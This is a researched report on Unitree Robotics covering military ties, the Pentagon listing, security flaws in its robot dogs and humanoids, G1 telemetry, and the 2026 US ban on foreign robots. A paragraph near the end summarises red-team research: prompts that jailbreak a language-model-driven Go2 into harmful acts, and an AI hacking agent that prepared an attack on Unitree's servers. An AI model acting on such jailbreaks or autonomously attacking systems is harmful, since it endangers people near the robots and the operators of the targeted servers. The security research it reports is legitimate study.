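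Sun's account fits the known facts better than a story of secret contracts, but it is hard to test. Unitree's 364-page draft prospectus does not mention the military, which Sun treats as evidence of how the system works, but a prospectus full of defence contracts would have supported the same conclusion. The argument also applies to almost any successful Chinese company in a strategic industry, so it is more informative about China's policy than about Unitree's own conduct.

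### American buyers

Unitree's defenders can point out that universities worldwide buy its robots, often because they can afford nothing else. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Wire China that there "just aren't American options that an academic lab could reasonably afford". Researchers at the University of California Santa Cruz used a Unitree quadruped to map a forest in three dimensions. US federal grants have paid for work to make the robots more agile and autonomous.

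American police forces buy them for similar reasons. The department in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for its first Unitree robot dog in 2025 and later bought two more for $4,625.50 each. It sends them ahead of officers into dangerous places, such as a building where a suspect has barricaded himself. A spokesman said Boston Dynamics and others had a much better product that Topeka could not afford. Los Angeles paid $277,918 for a Boston Dynamics robot in 2023.

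The US Army has also been a customer, setting aside more than $60,000 for four Unitree robots since 2023, The Wire China found. Federal agencies normally have to favour American goods, so the Army needed waivers. In September 2023 it obtained one for two robots. Martina calls them Go2s, but they are listed as Go1 EDUs in the waiver's title, as cited by the House committee. According to a 2024 waiver, a Unitree robot's unusual movement made it "highly applicable and effective" for work at the Army Research Laboratory, which had helped to fund the American research behind Unitree's designs.

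These purchases undermine the idea that selling a robot to a military laboratory makes its manufacturer part of that country's war effort, since Unitree would then belong to both sides. The American concern remains, because the Chinese state has far more power over Unitree than the US Army does. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that every American purchase also strengthens China's industrial and military capacity. Larger sales do help pay for research and production, but four robots make no difference to a company that sells thousands a year.

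### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Alibaba, a Unitree shareholder, joined the list the same day. The Pentagon had published a very similar list in February and quickly withdrawn it with little explanation, according to Dawn's *Pentagon accuses BYD, Baidu, Alibaba of aiding China’s military* (2026).

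To qualify, a company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States and provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export. It must also either have ties to the Chinese military or related state bodies, such as being owned by them or acting on their behalf, or be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to the defence industry. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a contributor needs only one of several links to the state, such as receiving assistance or policy guidance from the government or the Communist Party. Under the statute, being affiliated with the industry ministry or located in a military-civil fusion zone also counts.

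Martina reported that the Pentagon called Unitree a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". The listing is therefore not proof that Unitree sold anything to the PLA, and showing that it had not would not necessarily get it removed. Under this test, Wang's place on the ministry's committee and the company's base in Hangzhou's high-tech zone, which the House committee describes as a military-civil fusion hub, may matter more than any armed robot.

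The listing triggers two bans on Pentagon contracts, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or businesses they control. From 30 June 2027, it will also be unable to contract for goods or services that include a listed company's products. The second ban will matter more for Unitree because the company sells in the United States through independent distributors. That ban exempts components, so the Pentagon could still buy another company's robot with Unitree parts.

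The list does not freeze assets, block exports or stop Americans from investing, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*. It also does not prevent police forces, universities or private companies from buying robots, though the separate restrictions that the US communications regulator announced in July affect future models. Tougher measures could follow, because Congress has required the president to report on whether companies on the list also qualify for a Treasury list that bars Americans from trading their securities. That ban would matter more to Unitree now that its shares are publicly traded.

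China's foreign ministry called the Pentagon's list discriminatory and promised "necessary measures" to defend Chinese companies. The commerce ministry said on 13 June that it was "strongly dissatisfied", according to CNA's *China 'strongly dissatisfied' with Pentagon move against top Chinese tech firms* (2026). Some of the newly listed companies threatened to sue, but courts generally defer to the Pentagon in such cases. Unitree did not respond to Martina's questions in August, and it maintains that its robots are for civilian use.

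### Humanoids in uniform

All the armed Unitree robots in these cases have four legs. DW found that a widely shared video of armed robots modelled on the company's G1 humanoid was an AI-generated fake. In one scene, a robot reloads its rifle, and two seconds later the magazine has vanished.

The PLA is nevertheless interested in humanoids. In September 2026 Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents on their military use. He found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational PLA unit. In a 2025 paper, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology modelled two assault teams clearing a building with six combat robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles. They assumed equipment that might be available in five to ten years.

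The purchases were modest too. The PLA invited bids for one humanoid in May 2025, and in June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label training data for humanoids. Baptista could not establish whether anyone had won the earlier tenders or which robots any winners had supplied, so the records don't show whether Unitree was involved. The US Army also has a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities", with up to $1.25 million available for follow-on contracts.

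Humanoids still use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms maker, partly gets around this by letting a person control its Fuxi humanoid remotely. Juo-Min Chou of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research says robots with four legs, wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy in large numbers for simple scouting and carrying supplies.

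## Can outsiders watch or control the robots?

Security researchers have shown that outsiders could take control of several Unitree models and watch through the Go1's cameras over the internet. No public evidence shows that anyone used these weaknesses to spy on customers or harm them. Unitree has closed the Go1 access, but nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed its fixes for a later Bluetooth flaw. The US government used both cases to justify its July 2026 ban on new foreign-made robots.

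### The Go1's remote-access service

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who had earlier exposed flaws in DJI's drones, found the Go1 problem while tinkering with their own robots. Each Go1 came with CloudSail, a Chinese remote-access service that started whenever the robot did. Home and office networks normally block outside connections, and CloudSail is designed to get around this by creating a private tunnel to the device. Unitree did not mention the service in the robot's documentation or ask owners whether they wanted it, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, the hacker group that coordinated the disclosure.

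Anyone with the right access key could find connected robots and open their live camera feeds without logging in. The Go1 also shipped with a default password, which an intruder could use to take full control if the owner had not changed it. From there the intruder could try to reach other devices on the same network, which in a laboratory may matter more than the robot.

SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that researchers found 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, though only two were still active. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been exposed.

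MITRE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the official entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates the flaw medium, at 6.6 out of 10, though Axios called it critical. (AHA!'s text gives 6.1, but the factor ratings it lists produce a score of 6.6.) The potential damage gets the highest ratings, but the difficulty of the attack lowers the score, since an outsider first needs a privileged key.

The researchers told Unitree of their suspicions on Twitter on 2 December 2023, without proof. After confirming the flaw, they published their findings on 21 March 2025 without first notifying the company privately, and emailed it a day later. Unitree disabled the key within days of publication, but more than 15 months after the first warning. AHA!'s timeline gives the date as 23 March and Unitree's gives 24 March, a difference that time zones could explain. Unitree says it shut the whole service down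 on 29 March.

### Was it a backdoor?

Unitree accepts that the access existed. In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company said that it had reproduced the problem and that anyone with the key could control a robot and see its video. It blamed hackers for illegally obtaining the key, which it said the cloud provider had issued and stored.

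Unitree rejects the word "backdoor", saying it neither hid the service nor meant any harm. According to the company, owners who logged in to the robot could see the files, and the service was there to demonstrate remote control, a common feature in robots. It said an online service agreement mentioned the security risks. It also said that the Go1 was offline unless its owner connected it, that very few were online, and that later models had never used the same system.

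The point about visible files is weak, because an owner who has never heard of a service has no reason to look for it. A stolen key may explain how outsiders got in, but not why Unitree put the service on robots around the world without telling buyers. Unitree also says it changed the key, so it had some control over access even if another company stored the key. Unitree's claim about numbers is more convincing and fits the researchers' count of two active devices.

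Intent is much harder to establish. The researchers found remnants of an older tunnel program and an unfinished payment page, which could mean that Unitree had planned a paid remote-control service and abandoned it. They also wondered whether the page was a cover story. Makris told Axios they could not say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or whether this was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". Moolenaar, the House committee chair, called it "an intentional and dangerous breach", but no published evidence indicates that it was intentional. In MITRE's entry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded only a proof of concept, meaning that researchers have demonstrated the flaw but attackers are not known to have used it.

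The Go1 had a backdoor in the technical sense of an undisclosed way to bypass its owner's control. The evidence does not show that Unitree or the Chinese state ever watched anyone through the robot, so calling it a Chinese spying device goes beyond the evidence.

### A Bluetooth flaw that could spread

Unitree had said its newer robots were more secure. On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a different flaw in four of them, the Go2, B2, G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

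Owners use Bluetooth to send a new robot their Wi-Fi details. The robots encrypt these messages, but every unit uses the same keys, and the check on the sender is easy to pass. The software also fails to block commands inserted into the Wi-Fi details, so an attacker within Bluetooth range can take complete control of the robot.

That control includes the robot's own Bluetooth radio, so an infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them too. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. The self-spreading attack is a well-founded prediction, but they did not show it happening across a fleet. The physical danger depends on the model. A 50-kilogram quadruped moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules of energy, enough to injure someone severely, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026).

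Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree about this flaw in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, and Makris published the shared keys that month, which made an attack easier while the flaw was still unpatched. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them to customers soon. It did not say which flaws remained. No independent test appears to have confirmed the fixes, and Sabouri's 2026 survey cannot confirm them because it relies on public documents and earlier research. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network.

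Other makers' robots have flaws too. Sabouri's survey cites published vulnerabilities in the quadrupeds of Ghost Robotics, Unitree's American competitor. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are cheap and easy to get, so the number of known flaws is a poor guide to how its security compares with that of its rivals. Unitree can more fairly be criticized for sharing keys across robots, since Boston Dynamics gives each Spot its own and breaking into one does not expose the rest.

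Carefully worded prompts can also make a robot that takes orders through a language model perform harmful acts, as the RoboPAIR study showed with a Go2 in 2024. Sabouri still counts it among the few security studies that apply directly to quadrupeds. In 2025 researchers installed an AI hacking agent on a G1, where it found weaknesses in Unitree's own servers and prepared an attack that the researchers did not carry out.

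### What the G1 sends to its maker

That experiment was part of a study of the G1 by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*. They also found that the robot sent telemetry to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Each transmission covered the battery, the body's tilt, the torque and temperature of every joint, and the running software. Such data helps a manufacturer diagnose faults. But in a longer report on the same work, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found no privacy policy, request for consent or way to opt out, and argued that this broke European privacy law.

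It is far less certain that the G1 also sends sound and pictures. It has microphones, a camera, a laser scanner and software that can stream video to the cloud. Mayoral-Vilches wrote in the longer report's summary that the robot transmitted audio and visual data, but he and his colleagues conceded in the shorter paper that their limited inspection could not confirm this.

The study's own measurements suggest that the robot was not streaming video during a ten-minute capture on 9 September 2025. It sent about 215 kilobytes, an average of roughly 3 kilobits per second. Video normally needs hundreds of times that rate, and even phone-quality speech needs several times more. The study also gives a rate of about 1 megabit per second, but the robot could not have sustained that for ten minutes and sent only 215 kilobytes. A short capture does not rule out streaming at other times.

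Where the robots' data goes is also in dispute. Mayoral-Vilches says the servers are inside China's network infrastructure, and that the law there can oblige companies to give the government access to data. Unitree says its robots' data stays in the United States, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026). The G1's settings list one server for China and another for everywhere else. This is compatible with Unitree's account, but the settings don't show where the second server is.

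Mayoral-Vilches nevertheless rated the G1's security B+, and he and his colleagues called its design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Unitree protects the robot's settings with two layers of encryption. The researchers fully broke only the outer layer; the inner one depends on each robot's hardware. Their praise should be discounted somewhat, because their comparison table lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets even though they had found an identical key in every G1. The encryption also works partly against owners, since it stops them from changing the settings that control telemetry.

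### The American ban on new models

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get it. The day before, a group of national security agencies convened by the White House had sent the FCC a formal determination, which the law requires it to act on.

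The agencies said that dependence on foreign robots creates a supply-chain vulnerability that could disrupt the American economy and national security. They also said that an attacker could use networked robots to watch Americans, or could take control of the robots remotely.

The list covers mobile ground robots that work at a distance from their operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any dock, and have sensors, a network connection and control software. Besides humanoids and robot dogs, this includes many robot vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and delivery robots. The list excludes drones, road vehicles, medical devices and fixed factory arms.

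The ban covers every foreign country, including American allies, because under the supply-chain argument any foreign factory is a source that the United States does not control. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the cost of its parts, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The company's nationality does not matter, so the ban would cover an American company's robot built in Mexico but not a Unitree robot that met these requirements.

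The determination prominently cites Unitree's flaws, although it apparently does not name the company. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the agencies cited the September 2025 Bluetooth exploit and a "potentially pre-installed backdoor" in foreign quadrupeds, which matches the Go1 case. They also cited a flaw found in early 2026 that exposed cameras, microphones and floor plans in thousands of homes, but it involved household robots.

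Models that the FCC had already authorised are largely unaffected, as a fact sheet from the FCC (2026) and Sidley's analysis explain.

| Product or activity | Position since 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| New foreign-made models | Barred without an exemption |
| Models authorised earlier | Import, sale and use can continue |
| Software updates for those models | Allowed until at least 1 January 2029 if they reduce harm to consumers |
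| Hardware changes to those models | Barred without a separate waiver |
| Actuators, batteries and other parts sold separately | Not covered |
| Purchases by the federal government | Not affected |

The software allowance matters for security. Without it, Unitree could not have sent American owners a repair for the Bluetooth flaw.

Only the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, can exempt a foreign-made robot. Manufacturers must apply by 1 January 2028, disclose their ownership and suppliers, and set out plans for hiring, factory space and investment in the United States. The FCC has since granted its first robotics waiver, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. Unitree looks unlikely to get an exemption, because the department put it on the Section 1260H list in June.

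### Does the ban fit the risk?

The exemption process is the ban's weakest point as a security measure. Applications cover where a company designed and built its robot but include no questions about security, The Decoder reports, citing The Verge. A foreign manufacturer could qualify by promising an American factory even if its robots still shared one set of keys. The ban also allows continued sales of the G1 and Go2, which have a known history of flaws, while excluding any safer successor.

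China's government accused Washington of protectionism, according to PBS News' *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban, calls it primarily a security measure but welcomes the "protected commercial market" it gives American manufacturers. Both sides thus agree that the ban shields American manufacturers from competition. That protection makes sense if the worry is that China could cut off supplies, but it does little to prevent hacking unless American robots prove more secure.

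Unitree earned 13.3% of its 2025 revenue in the United States, or about 225 million yuan ($31 million). Losing all of that would hurt, but it is only about a third of the revenue the company added year on year in the first nine months of 2026. The loss would also be gradual. According to TMTPost's *宇树科技：FCC相关禁令不会影响公司现有主要产品*, Unitree said in its updated prospectus that the FCC had already authorised its main products, including the G1, H2, R1, Go2, B2 and A2. It also warned that new models might never reach American buyers, but this did not deter investors when the shares began trading three weeks later.

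A financial analyst quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected no material slowdown in China's humanoid development, given the country's manufacturing base and other export markets. That seems right for the industry as a whole. Unitree has more to lose over time, because its product line changes quickly and hardware improvements to an authorised robot need new permission. Its list of authorised products does not include the G1+ or the "Superman" humanoid.

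American laboratories can keep buying the Unitree models they already use, along with spare parts. They will have difficulty when those models age and researchers elsewhere move to better ones, since comparable American robots cost far more. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who said the ban could slow American robotics research. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible for university groups with small budgets. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots that can enter under its research and development allowance from 4,000 to 40. That would close off much of the remaining route for models without authorisation.

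Congress was considering its own restrictions before the FCC acted. On 3 June 2026 Moolenaar, fellow Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Jennifer McClellan introduced the GUARD Act (Guarding the U.S. Against Adversarial Robotics Dominance). It would require national security agencies to review humanoids and quadrupeds from China and some other countries, according to The Washington Times (2026). At a House hearing on 22 July, Robbins (2026), speaking for the uncrewed vehicle industry's trade group AUVSI, urged the committee to advance the bill and also called for public investment in American robot makers. The bill was still in committee then and appears not to have moved since. The House's annual defence bill contains a separate measure aimed at humanoid robots from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026).
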